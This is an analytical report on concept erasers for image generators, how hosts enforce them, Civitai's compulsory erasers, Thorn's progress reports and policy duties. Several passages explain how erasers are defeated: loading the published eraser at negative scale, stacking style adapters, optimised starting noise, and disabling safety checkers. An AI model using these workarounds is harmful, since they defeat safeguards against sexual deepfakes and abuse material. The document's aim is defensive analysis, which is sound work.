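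Many users objected. Some accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Users also noticed that adding the name of the game artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt no longer produced his style, and suspected that Stability AI had removed artists on purpose. Mostaque denied this and said that the new version used a different text encoder, whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities.

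Mostaque also told critics that they could add sexual content back by fine-tuning. He thought it was easier to add something to a model than to remove it, so a base model should leave out contested material and let others build on it. He was conceding that users can undo filtering. *HOSE* (2026) still describes data filtering as a necessary first line of defence that users can get round with fine-tuning or carefully written prompts.

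Filtering also left much of the nudity in place, as Gandikota and colleagues' counts showed. Lu and colleagues used the same prompts to compare filtering with MACE. The NudeNet detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 586 in those from version 2.1, which also had filtered training data, and 111 after erasure with MACE. These totals include armpits, bellies and feet, which many people wouldn't call nudity. Without those, the counts are 362, 262 and 36, so filtering cut the stricter count by 28% and MACE cut it by 90%.

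The comparison tests only one filter, from 2022, and a stricter one might do much better. It also tests the models only as released, and MACE's lead on nudity may disappear after fine-tuning. Filtering has practical drawbacks too. The publisher must decide what to exclude before training starts, but can train an eraser in response to a complaint that arrives a year later. Retraining the model on filtered data takes far more computation than training an eraser. An artist's style is harder to filter than nudity because imitations and unlabelled copies of the paintings can appear anywhere in the data.

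A publisher starting a new model can use both methods. Filtering removes the most dangerous material before training, and a merged eraser suppresses what gets through or what people complain about later. If someone then undoes the eraser or recovers the base, they get a model trained on the filtered data. Neither method can withhold the original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other models that are already public.

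## Services that load the eraser on every request

A hosted service can enforce an eraser even when the base model is public, because users receive only the images and don't run the model themselves. But many services let users load their own adapters, and an adapter can restore the erased concept.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a service offers several models, accepts uploaded adapters and loads a Van Gogh eraser on every request. A user chooses Stable Diffusion 1.5, adds an adapter trained on photographs of her dog, sets that adapter's scale to 0.8, and asks for a picture of the dog in a village, in the style of Van Gogh.

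The service decides which settings a user's request can include. If the eraser's scale is not one of them, no request can set it to 0 or −1. Each request also comes from an account, which the service can suspend. A user with a downloaded copy can change every setting and has no account for the service to suspend.

The server then checks the form. It can refuse a model it has no eraser for, an adapter it doesn't recognise, a scale that is too high or a prompt that breaks its rules. Software on a home computer can run the same checks, but the computer's owner can delete them.

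Next, the server loads the files, and each layer computes

y = (W + s_E E + s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …)x

Here E is the eraser's change to the weights and s_E is the scale the service has fixed. D₁ and D₂ are the changes from the user's own adapters, at the scales she chose. The service has to get the eraser's file, base model, scale, sign and gate right once for everybody, while each home user has to do it separately. It can also fix other settings that affect erasure, such as the number of denoising steps and the starting noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, used optimised starting noise to bring back erased concepts for more than half of their test prompts, on average, against each of eight existing erasing methods. To calculate that noise, they needed the erased model's weights, which a service can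 keep private.

The server can scan each finished picture before the user sees it, and human moderators can check the scanner's work. According to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* for April 2024 to April 2025, the company's moderators review flagged prompts and images as well as some that the filters didn't flag. Reviewing unflagged material can reveal what the filters miss. Business customers can also attach an identifier to each request to trace misuse to one of their own users. When the generator runs on a home computer, only the user sees the prompts and images.

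### When a user's adapter works against the eraser

Forced loading ensures that the eraser's term is in the sum, but the user can still change the total by adding other adapters. In the running example, the eraser lowers the Van Gogh style from 1.0 to 0.1. If the user adds a style adapter that contributes +0.7, the layer's output goes back up to 0.8, and the picture still has most of the style even though the service loaded the right eraser at the right scale.

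If the service has published its eraser, a user can upload the same file as a personal adapter and give it a negative scale. At a scale of −1, the uploaded copy contributes +0.9, which cancels the −0.9 from the copy the service loads and restores the base model's 1.0. A service that relies on forced loading therefore has a reason to keep the file private, or at least to check uploads for it.

Conflicts can also arise by accident. An adapter for thick oil paint might add a little of Van Gogh's style, and the eraser might in turn degrade the oil-paint effect. *DyME* notes that combining several LoRAs can make concepts conflict and can make a person or character lose their likeness, even when none of the adapters is an eraser.

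SPM's runtime gate can also let a user's adapter restore an erased style when the prompt doesn't name it. DreamBooth, a popular way to personalise a generator, ties the new pictures to a rare word, as *Erased or Dormant?* explains. Suppose a user's adapter draws Van Gogh's style in response to a made-up word, and the prompt never names him. The base model then contributes none of the style and the adapter contributes 0.7. If the gate computes a γ of 0.3 for this prompt, the eraser removes at most 0.27 and leaves 0.43. Without the gate, it could remove all of the style. A service could switch the gate off whenever a request includes a personal adapter, but the eraser would then do more damage to unrelated pictures.

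Published tests of erased models with personal adapters are scarce. *Erased or Dormant?* provides the nearest evidence, showing that DreamBooth training on pictures of an erased concept brought the concept back. But that training changed the erased model's own weights, while a service would keep its eraser in place and add the user's adapter beside it. The result is also little help in estimating how often an ordinary adapter for a pet or a costume revives an erased style, which would matter to a service with mostly honest customers.

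Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did test popular adapters in *LoRAShield*, but they put the protection in the adapter itself. Their method lets a sharing platform edit an uploaded LoRA so that it no longer draws something its owner objects to. The edit makes the words for the unwanted concept have the same effect as harmless words, while a penalty keeps the rest of the file close to the original. Chen and colleagues edited nudity out of a LoRA for a 3D-rendering style, which lowered its nudity score from 0.63 to 0.02. When they combined the edited LoRA with five popular LoRAs from CivitAI, the score stayed at or below 0.08.

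That is encouraging, but most of the test was easy. In three of the five combinations, the unedited LoRA also scored 0.10 or less, so the edit had little nudity to prevent. In the other two, the edit lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.08 and from 0.22 to 0.02. Two hard cases are too few to show how a compulsory eraser would handle the range of adapters that users upload.

### Remedies and what they cost

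The surest remedy is to refuse personal adapters altogether, as vLLM's image server does when the operator has merged an adapter at start-up. The service then loses every customer who wants images of a personal subject, such as their own dog. As a compromise, the service can keep a list of approved adapters and test each one together with the eraser before adding it. The number of adapters makes this difficult. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained on CivitAI in a single month.

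Limiting each adapter's scale is easy but gives weak protection. A maximum of 0.5 would cut the style adapter's contribution from 0.7 to 0.35 and leave a style strength of 0.45. Two such adapters would bring it back to 0.8, so the service has to limit the total scale as well. Even then, the scale only multiplies the numbers in the file, and the person who trains the adapter can make those larger. The server could measure their size, but some harmless adapters also make large changes.

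Testing adapters one at a time doesn't show what they do together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a service has 1,000 approved adapters and tests each combination with 20 pictures, which takes a minute at three seconds per picture. On one graphics card, testing the adapters singly takes about 17 hours. Testing every pair takes 347 days, and testing every set of three takes 316 years. These figures assume that each adapter is tested at only one scale.

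Such tests are also illegal for some content. Trying to generate images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States and elsewhere, even to check a safeguard. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore looked for a way to screen adapters without producing images. They attach the adapter to the base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the activity of some internal layers over several denoising steps, never decoding the result into an image. A classifier then compares the averaged record with those of adapters whose training material is known.

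Suriyakumar and colleagues compared the new method with a classifier that reads an adapter's weights directly, using roughly a thousand SDXL adapters from CivitAI, some trained on sexual images and some not. Both at first scored about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then rescaled the adapters' weights, as an uploader might to disguise a file. The classifier's score fell to 0.83 because it had relied partly on the size of the weights, while the new method scored 0.94.

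The method also recognised every adapter in a small abuse-related set, which authorised organisations held and the researchers never handled directly. But for the FLUX model, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless adapters, so a platform that receives 100,000 harmless adapters a month would have about 4,200 to review by hand. The method is meant to detect only adapters trained directly on forbidden material. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave combinations of adapters out of its scope, so two adapters could pass separately and still overcome the eraser together.

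Blocking uploads by hash takes almost no computation. The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the uploaded file, and compares it with the hashes of known harmful files. This check produces almost no false alarms, but it can't recognise a new adapter, and changing a single number in a known one usually changes its hash.

A platform could also edit every upload. LoRAShield takes about 14 seconds per adapter, so one graphics card could process 100,000 adapters in about 16 days. Users would get back altered files, although Chen and colleagues found that the edit changed ordinary pictures less than using a new random seed did. The researchers concede that someone could train a fresh LoRA on pictures generated with the protected one.

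Scanning the finished picture is the only remedy that covers every combination of adapters, because it doesn't depend on which adapter added the style. But scanners make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a million pictures break the rules, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It stops 9,000 pictures, misses 1,000, and flags 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Reviewing the flagged pictures by hand requires staff, and customers have to accept that strangers may look at their pictures.

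Some systems steer generation away from unwanted content by using words for that content as a negative prompt. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this works poorly on erased models, because they no longer respond properly to the words even though they retain some of the concept. Replacing the words with a representation extracted from the erased model restored much of the benefit. A service that combines an eraser with another safeguard should therefore test the two together, since adding up their separate success rates may overstate the protection.

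### Safeguards that customers can switch off

False alarms are also why some services let customers switch safeguards off. Replicate, a company that runs models for developers, had a safety checker that looked for nudity and violence in finished pictures. According to its help page *Safety checking*, online in January 2025, the checker was on for anyone who used SDXL, Flux or their fine-tuned versions through the website, but developers who sent requests through the API could disable it. Replicate explained that the checker sometimes flagged safe pictures and that developers might prefer to use their own.

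The difference between website and API makes some sense, because a website visitor sees the picture directly, while a developer may add a different check before anyone sees it. But Replicate's explanation doesn't mention any proof that the developer has added one. For an API customer, the checker is therefore as optional as an eraser file on a home computer, except that Replicate still handles the request and can close the account.

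Replicate's users can also upload models. One of them, lucataco93, published a copy of the SDXL package without its filter, saying that the filter raised false alarms during LoRA training. If a safeguard, whether a filter or an eraser, is part of a package that users can replace, the service has to enforce it from outside the package or accept that it is optional.

The same request format can let users load private adapters and turn off the safety checker. Cloudflare offers an image model through another company, Pruna, and publishes the model's input format. One field takes a password that gives access to private LoRAs, and another disables the safety checker, which is on by default. Cloudflare passes the password on to Pruna, so the company that receives the request isn't the one that loads the adapter. Companies that split the work this way have to agree which of them forces the eraser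 to load.

Some hosts let customers turn off some safeguards but not others. In Eachlabs' *Safety Checker*, the filter for sexual content is on by default, and customers can turn it off for certain models. The ban on child sexual abuse material always applies, and the company may refuse or report a request whatever its settings. A host could treat erasers the same way, letting customers turn off the Van Gogh eraser but not an eraser for child sexual abuse material.

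Stability AI staff evaluate a customer's application before disabling any default safeguards. *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards* requires a detailed description of the customer's own moderation, evidence that it works, such as a demonstration or certification, and a signed agreement in which the customer accepts responsibility for the content. This is much stricter than a field in a form. But the published process describes no later inspection, so Stability AI might not notice if a customer's moderation gets worse after approval.

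Stability AI's transparency report also lists "safety LoRAs" and fine-tuning among the measures the company applies to models before release, while prompt filters and image classifiers run in the API. The company doesn't specify whether approved customers lose only the filters or the safety LoRAs too. If the LoRAs stay in place, the customers' own moderation has less to catch.

### Invoke's hosted and open-source versions

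Invoke offered its image-generation software both as a hosted service and as an open-source program, and the two are useful to compare because one company designed the safeguards for both. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), written for the child-protection organisation Thorn, describes those safeguards as of January 2025. The information comes from Invoke, and Thorn didn't check it. None of the safeguards was an eraser, but an eraser would operate under the same conditions.

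| | Hosted version | Open-source version |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of prompts | Yes | None reported |
| Blocking of known abusive models by hash | Yes | Yes |
| Bans for repeated abuse | Yes | None reported |
| Automatic scanning of finished pictures | No | None reported |
| Abusive prompts detected since July 2024 | 2,822 | Unknown |

Invoke reported all 2,822 prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It told Portnoff that it hadn't expected so many attempts on a commercial service, where customers paid by card and Invoke used the card details to recognise people it had already banned. If people try this when they can be identified, others probably try it where nobody is watching. But the open-source version sends no usage data to Invoke, so Invoke has no comparable figure for it.

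The figures from hosted services are incomplete too. Invoke said it knew of no abusive prompt that its monitoring had missed, but it didn't scan finished pictures, so it had little chance of noticing one. No attempted upload had matched Thorn's list of model hashes, which could mean that such models are rare on paid services, that their users prefer to run them at home, or that users had altered the files.

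The hosted service and the open-source program both use the hash check. On the hosted service, a user couldn't get past it without changing the file. In the open-source program, a user can also remove the check, because the licence allows anyone to modify the code. They could likewise remove any code that forces an eraser to load.

The hosted service closed in October 2025, after Invoke's founders joined Adobe. Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued* directs former customers to the open-source version and lists complete control over their data and the ability to run the software on their own hardware among its advantages. These are real benefits for most people, but the monitoring and bans depended on the hosted service and ended with it. The software remained available, and Invoke's *All versions since v6.9.0* lists a community release made after the business had closed.

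### Hosting without enforcement

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a safeguard, but it still has to choose to do so. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let visitors run a model in the browser. Its content policy prohibits sexual content made without consent. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined how far the apps enforced this policy.

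Researchers collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code. Only 3% of the Spaces showed signs of checking their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. The researchers then prompted the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the nine did so after a single plain request. Reading an app's code could miss a check that runs elsewhere, but the second test suggests that the models offered little protection.

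Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces to see what people ask for. They recorded the requests for a week and answered each with an error message, so no pictures were made. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound, since they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual content. The figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error may reword a request and try again several times. The researchers recorded no account details, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. Even a much lower share would be a serious problem for a platform with 1.5 million Spaces.

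Hugging Face could require every image-editing Space to load an eraser or scan its output, instead of leaving this to whoever built the app. Erasers would first need to be tested on image editing, because most published results cover pictures generated from text alone, whereas an editor starts from a photograph. Output scanning is closer to ready. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images.

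Officials responded to the findings within days. In a letter dated 30 July, US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space had to pass before it became public (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting platform and the media regulator.

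Hugging Face had faced similar questions a year earlier about models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from the news site Transformer, the company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of. User reports can lead to an app or model being removed after someone has found it. A compulsory eraser or scanner would act on every request, including requests to apps that nobody has reported yet.

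## Civitai's use of compulsory erasers

Civitai, which lets people download image models or run them on its website, is the best-documented case of a service forcing its users to load erasers. It did so mainly to stop its generator from producing sexual images of children. Because the same model is often available both ways, Civitai's experience is a good test of how much forced loading can protect against.

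### An optional safeguard becomes compulsory

In December 2023, the news site 404 Media published an investigation into the images that Civitai's users were generating. Executives at OctoML, the company that generated the images for Civitai, had said that some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai introduced two safeguards on the day the investigation appeared.

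One of them blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested it that week, it protected some celebrities but not others.

The other was an embedding, a small file of learned numbers that works like an extra word in the prompt. Like an eraser, an embedding can steer a model without changing its weights. Civitai already offered one called Civitai Safe Helper, which users could add if they wanted less explicit pictures. A new one, Civitai Safe Helper (Minor), steered the model away from drawing children. The website added it whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword in a prompt, and users could not choose whether it loaded.

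Civitai had applied the new embedding to more than 1.4 million images by that evening. Some users were puzzled to find a file they hadn't chosen attached to their pictures, with no named author and little explanation, and one called it "a little shady". Civitai promised only that the file would push the model away from drawing children as far as the technology allowed.

OctoML then added its own filter for sexual images, which Civitai's staff expected to block many harmless pictures. Soon afterwards, OctoML stopped working with Civitai. Civitai couldn't remove the filter, but it could change suppliers, and within days it told users that it had found a possible replacement.

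### Separate erasers combined into one file

On 10 April 2024 Civitai announced that it had developed its own SPMs, based on published research. It said they could disable a model's ability to generate harmful content without reducing the quality of other pictures. Some widely used open models were trained on both adult sexual images and pictures of children, and Civitai said its SPMs could remove the concept of children from these models after training.

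Stability AI had followed the same reasoning when it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Civitai allowed adult content, so it erased the concept of children instead.

An eraser like that would ruin a picture of a birthday party if it were always active. Civitai later described its SPMs as preventing certain combinations of content, but an SPM responds to a single concept and can't detect a combination. The surrounding software probably applies the eraser based on the prompt, as it did with the embedding. An error at that step could leave the eraser off when it was needed, even on a server that Civitai controlled.

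The announcement included no test results. Civitai said only that SPMs had been in testing on its platform and had shown promise, and that it was considering releasing the technology as open source.

Civitai describes its method in its code repository. It trains a separate SPM for each concept, combines them into one file as people combine LoRAs, and tests the result on the situations each SPM was trained for. It then adjusts the combination and tests again. This merges the erasers only with each other and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so Civitai can still update the file or attach it to another model of the same family.

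The repository provides configuration files for training SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion, a popular model derived from SDXL. The recommended graphics card memory is 20 GB for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 GB for SDXL. A small service could rent a 48 GB card, but few people own one.

The result depends on how much weight each SPM gets in the combined file, but the notes don't include the weights. Suppose three erasers each reduce their own concept from 1.0 to 0.1 when used separately. If Civitai averages them, each works at a third of its strength and leaves 0.7 of its concept. If it adds them at full strength, each leaves 0.1, but their side effects add up.

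SPM's runtime gate normally limits those side effects by comparing the prompt with the name of one target. A combined file has several targets, so the program can't calculate a multiplier for each unless it keeps the parts separate.

### One protection for everyone and one that users can switch off

Civitai's *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (January 2025) describes two protections in the company's image generator. One applied to every generation and was meant to keep minors out of sexual or suggestive images. The other removed all sexual content, but only when the user's "mature" setting was off. Civitai called it an optional feature for people who didn't want such content.

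SPMs probably provided at least part of the protection, although the post doesn't name them. Civitai wrote that the protections had worked well with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony, the same three model families as in its training files, and the drawbacks it listed are typical of adapters.

A user who wants sexual pictures can therefore turn the mature setting on, but no setting turns off the protection for minors.

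### What Thorn found

In April 2024 Civitai and nine other companies made child-safety commitments organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology's effects on society. Among other things, Civitai promised to minimise its hosting of other people's models that could generate abuse material. Thorn's reports on the companies' progress rely on the companies' own answers, which Thorn did not check.

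In the first report, from 2024, Portnoff found that Civitai used SPMs only for models running on its own servers. It didn't require similar protection in downloadable models, so anyone who downloaded a model could run it without the erasers. Portnoff concluded that Civitai would have to extend the protection to downloadable models, where necessary, to meet its commitment.

Civitai had already restricted some models to its own servers, where it could apply its filters and SPMs. This stops people who don't yet have a model from bypassing those protections, but Civitai can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or shared elsewhere.

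Portnoff rated Civitai's hosting of models as "some progress". Civitai cited its SPM erasers under a separate commitment, to invest in research and new technology, and Portnoff saw no gap there. The same erasers could therefore fully satisfy that commitment even though their coverage was too limited to meet the one on hosting.

Portnoff recorded no further progress for August to October 2024, and Civitai said other work had taken priority. The next report, for November 2024 to January 2025, described a first attempt to go beyond hosted generation. Civitai told Portnoff that it had evaluated SPMs for the other models on its site, had applied its approach to one series of models, and was testing whether to extend this to all models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

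Civitai hoped that SPMs would eliminate these models' ability to produce abuse material. Even a merged eraser cannot guarantee this while people still have the unedited models.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), an annual report that continues the series, covers April 2024 to April 2025. The table compares Civitai's running totals since it made the commitments.

| Civitai's own figures | To January 2025 | To April 2025 |
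|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged as violations | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Generated images confirmed as child abuse material | 178 | 191 |
| Models removed because they could produce such material | 198 | 282 |
| Removed models restored with mitigations | 15 | 15 |

Civitai removed another 84 models between the two reports and restored none, so the share of removed models it had restored fell from 7.6% to 5.3%. Adding safeguards was still a rare alternative to removing a model. The reports don't specify whether the safeguards in the 15 restored models were SPMs, or whether people could download those models.

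Progress on the trial seems to have stalled too. Portnoff and Simpson describe it in the same terms as the previous report did, with one series of models covered and tests under way for the rest. A planned system for testing newly uploaded models before publication also seems to have stalled. In 2024 Civitai hoped to have a trial version "later this year", and it repeated that forecast in both reports published in 2025.

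None of these figures measures how well the SPMs worked. Civitai said that the 252,511 flagged prompts were 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. The prompt filter stopped many attempts before the model generated an image, and human reviewers and user reports caught others later. The count of 178 confirmed images therefore depends on Civitai's detection as well as its erasers. Isolating the effect of the SPMs would require running the same prompts with and without them, which is illegal for this kind of content.

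In 2024 Portnoff noted that Civitai did not automatically scan finished pictures. By January 2025 it was scanning every picture from its hosted models with detectors that it said were 75% to 80% accurate. If that accuracy held for ordinary traffic, the detectors would misjudge 200,000 to 250,000 of every million pictures, and human reviewers would have to sort out the false alarms. Portnoff nevertheless saw no remaining gap in this area, a rating that shows a safeguard exists but gives little information about how well it works.

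Thorn (2025) has since moved all participating companies to annual reports, so the public gets updates on Civitai less often than in the first year.

### Why Civitai wanted a replacement

In April 2024, Civitai promised that SPMs wouldn't compromise picture quality. In the January 2025 post, it acknowledged that its existing protections sometimes affected quality or conflicted with users' LoRAs. They were also hard to use on other generation services or in its planned video tools, and hard to adapt to newer model families such as Flux and AuraFlow.

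One would expect all four problems with adapters, which can work against each other and must match their base model. Such conflicts affect many customers on a site built around sharing LoRAs. A service that buys pictures from another company may be unable to attach an eraser at all.

Civitai offered $1,000 for a replacement that would change the prompt rather than the model. A small language model on Civitai's own hardware would check each prompt before generation. In the compulsory mode, it would delete any words that referred to minors from sexual or suggestive prompts. In the optional mode, it would delete the sexual words. It would leave all other prompts unchanged.

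Civitai had already tried this with several language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with varying success. It asked for written instructions and examples that would make an existing model do the job reliably, rather than for a new model. It also assured users that the system would add no new restrictions and would not apply to uploads.

A prompt rewriter works with any generator that accepts text, including video models, and can't conflict with a LoRA's weights. But it can only remove what the prompt mentions. Schramowski and colleagues found that neutral prompts could still produce nudity, and a user's LoRA can add content that isn't in the prompt. An eraser attached to the model might suppress such content. With a rewriter alone, Civitai would have to catch it in the finished image.

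### Scanning against written policies

Ten months later, Civitai described its earlier moderation in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). At the start of 2025, it had relied on text-matching rules for 18,000 concepts and their variants, OpenAI's service for checking prompts, and SPMs for the base models it supported. Civitai wrote that this had mostly worked, but that each new problem took days to fix because a developer had to write the fix and a colleague had to review it.

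Erasers are especially slow to change. To cover a new concept, Civitai would have to train an SPM for every model family, combine it with the others and test the whole file again. Lyu and colleagues report 1.2 GPU-hours for one eraser, so covering 18,000 concepts would take 21,600 GPU-hours for a single family. Combining that many erasers would probably also seriously degrade ordinary pictures.

In March 2025 Civitai began scanning generated images with a vision-language model. Civitai wrote its rules as policies using software from the company Moonbounce. Staff could change a policy, test it on hundreds of stored images and deploy it without waiting for a developer.

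Civitai's example of the benefit came a month later, when its payment processors required it to cover several new categories of content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm under this pressure. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people's likenesses. Civitai says it added the new categories to its scanner within hours, and that this would have taken weeks with the old system.

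In May 2025 Civitai added human judgement through Knights of New Order, a game in which users rate images. According to Civitai, users submit millions of ratings a month. The company uses these ratings to correct individual mistakes and find weaknesses in its policies.

Scanning works with any base model and any LoRAs, so it avoids the main problems Civitai had with erasers. Its disadvantage is that the forbidden picture is already on the server when the scanner finds it, whereas a successful eraser prevents the model from generating it.

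Civitai's evidence that the new system works is mostly commercial. Civitai had doubted that it would ever get standard payment processing, but in October 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a version of the site that accepts card payments through Stripe. It credits its moderation for this. Stripe's approval suggests that an outsider found the controls acceptable, but Civitai's account includes no error rates.

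### Whether the erasers still run

In *From Regex to Real-Time*, Civitai describes SPMs in the past tense. Its list of the safeguards running in November 2025 includes text scanning, image classification, detection of real people, work with Thorn to detect abuse material, and community ratings, but not SPMs. However, Civitai doesn't say it switched them off. Portnoff and Simpson, whose report came out a month earlier with data up to April, still describe SPMs as part of Civitai's hosted generator.

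Civitai's undated developer documentation fits the move towards scanning. *ShieldstralModeration* describes a tool that checks a prompt against plain-language rules, with a yes-or-no question for each. The tool in *XGuardModeration* scores prompts against moderation labels, and the one in *MediaRating* classifies finished media. All three tools work separately from the generator's weights.

The company's own updates, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), don't mention SPMs in the four weeks to 20 November 2026. This is weak evidence, because a list of new features is unlikely to mention a safeguard that kept running. But the updates do show that the generator now offers models outside the three families in the SPM training files. In a single week Civitai added MiniMax H3 Image, FIBO 2.0 and Seedream 5.5.

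MiniMax H3 Image also accepts reference images. For the annual report, Civitai had told Portnoff and Simpson that its hosted models didn't accept images from users. A reference image can introduce something the prompt doesn't mention, so checking prompts alone protects less than it did then.

Civitai's training tool still supports Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so the old SPMs could still be useful for images made with those models. Civitai probably no longer treats SPMs as a main safeguard, and it is unclear whether the site still loads them for the older model families.

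By autumn 2026 Civitai also ran two sites, civitai.com and civitai.red. Since early November, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. Both listings lead to the same model files.

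## What an optional eraser should count for in law, licences and commitments

Thorn's reports gave Civitai's erasers full credit under a promise to invest in new technology, but found that their coverage fell short of a separate promise about hosting models. Anyone who writes a law, licence or pledge about erasers has to decide which duties to impose, because a removable eraser can easily satisfy some duties without meeting others at all.

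### Four duties

A rule meant to stop a generator from imitating Van Gogh could require someone to offer an eraser, switch it on by default, prevent its removal, or release only a model that can't draw the style. The table shows who could carry out each duty. A deployer here is an organisation that puts a model to use, such as a school that runs a picture tool for its pupils.

| Duty | Who can carry it out | How an inspector could check |
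|---|---|---|
| Offer an eraser | The developer, or a site that distributes the model | Download the file and compare pictures made with and without it |
| Switch it on by default | Whoever packages the software: developer, host or deployer | Install the software afresh, change no settings and ask for the style |
| Forbid its removal | A host, on its own servers; a user, only by obeying the rule | Try to switch the eraser off or counteract it through an ordinary account |
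| Keep the capability out | The developer, before release | Attack the released weights with prompts and further training, and look for an unerased copy |

Offering an eraser takes little effort and helps people who want it. A rule should require that the eraser fit the current base model and come with a recommended scale. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering a file that barely works.

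Loading the eraser by default protects people who never open the settings, and an inspector can test for this without seeing any code. But the developer of an open model controls only its own package. Many people run the same weights in other developers' programs, which would also have to load the eraser. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that hobbyists who build on released models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to maintain safeguards.

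A host can comply with a ban on removing the eraser by forcing it to load and limiting the adapters that users add. Someone with the weights at home can still remove the eraser, so the ban relies on that person's compliance, and evidence of a breach usually appears only after they share the pictures.

Keeping the capability out of the release is the only one of these duties that restrains an uncooperative user at home, but it is also the hardest to verify, because tests can't prove that a capability is absent. For child abuse material, testing directly is a crime in many countries. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) suggests the lawful substitute of testing separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, while a model that lacks either ability is probably much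 safer.

An eraser is weak evidence that this last duty has been met. Kale and colleagues argue that abuse material calls for exact unlearning, a strict guarantee that the material has no effect on what the model produces. They say concept erasure gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which adversarial prompts can defeat. Nobody has established how completely training data must be filtered before a model can't depict something, and Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem.

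### Flexibility, responsibility and openness

Lyu and colleagues make the best case for keeping erasers optional. They imagine a library with one eraser per concept, from which a provider picks the set that local laws and social norms require. Suppose a company serves three countries. One protects a certain performer's likeness, another restricts a political symbol, and the third does neither. The company can keep one model and load only the erasers each country requires. If it merged the erasers into the model instead, it would need three full-sized models and would have to rebuild one whenever a law changed.

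This argument holds for a provider that runs the model itself and has to obey the law in question. It fails when the law is meant to restrain the person loading the eraser. It also assumes that a new eraser is quick to make and deploy, while Civitai found that written scanning policies were faster to change. And the laws discussed below differ more in which act they regulate, such as supplying a tool or publishing a picture, than in which concepts they cover. Swapping erasers wouldn't help a company with that difference.

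Critics worry that optional safeguards let developers pass responsibility to users. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew gave the first release of Stable Diffusion, with its removable safety checker, as an example in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022). Stability AI had also planned to give the weights only to people who applied for them, but the weights leaked a few days before the planned release. Casper and colleagues argue that companies should answer for all the foreseeable consequences of a release, and that limits on what a system can do count only if they stay fixed.

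Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data took over 100,000 times as much computation as training an SPM eraser, so if a regulator gave an optional eraser the same credit as filtering, few developers would choose to filter. Buyers could also misunderstand a phrase such as "includes a nudity eraser". A head teacher might reasonably take it to mean that pupils can't generate nudity, even if nobody has loaded the eraser.

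But it is fair for developers and users to share some of the responsibility. A developer can't know what each user will draw, and a person who removes a safeguard in order to harm someone is more to blame than the person who supplied it. Measures that people can get round may also help, and Casper and colleagues themselves think they can hinder abuse by adding friction. That argument supports loading an eraser by default more than offering it as an option, since an eraser that users have to find and load doesn't hinder anyone who doesn't want it.

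A law requiring safeguards that no user could remove would reduce or end benefits of open release, because publishers could be certain of complying only by keeping the weights private. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that open models let researchers and authorities look "under the hood" and let developers everywhere build on them. Research on erasers supports the first claim, since most of the experiments that exposed their weaknesses required the weights, including those that recovered a base model from merged versions and those that revived erased concepts by further training.

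Casper and colleagues reply that general-purpose image generators mostly provide entertainment, and that this benefit doesn't justify the damage sexual deepfakes do to victims. Their judgement dates from 2022 and leaves out commercial and scientific uses that have grown since. A less drastic answer is to limit the strictest duty to a few severe harms. Stability AI already filters unsafe images out of the training data for the models it develops alone, and still publishes the weights. Outsiders can still inspect such a model, but users lose some lawful material along with the unlawful.

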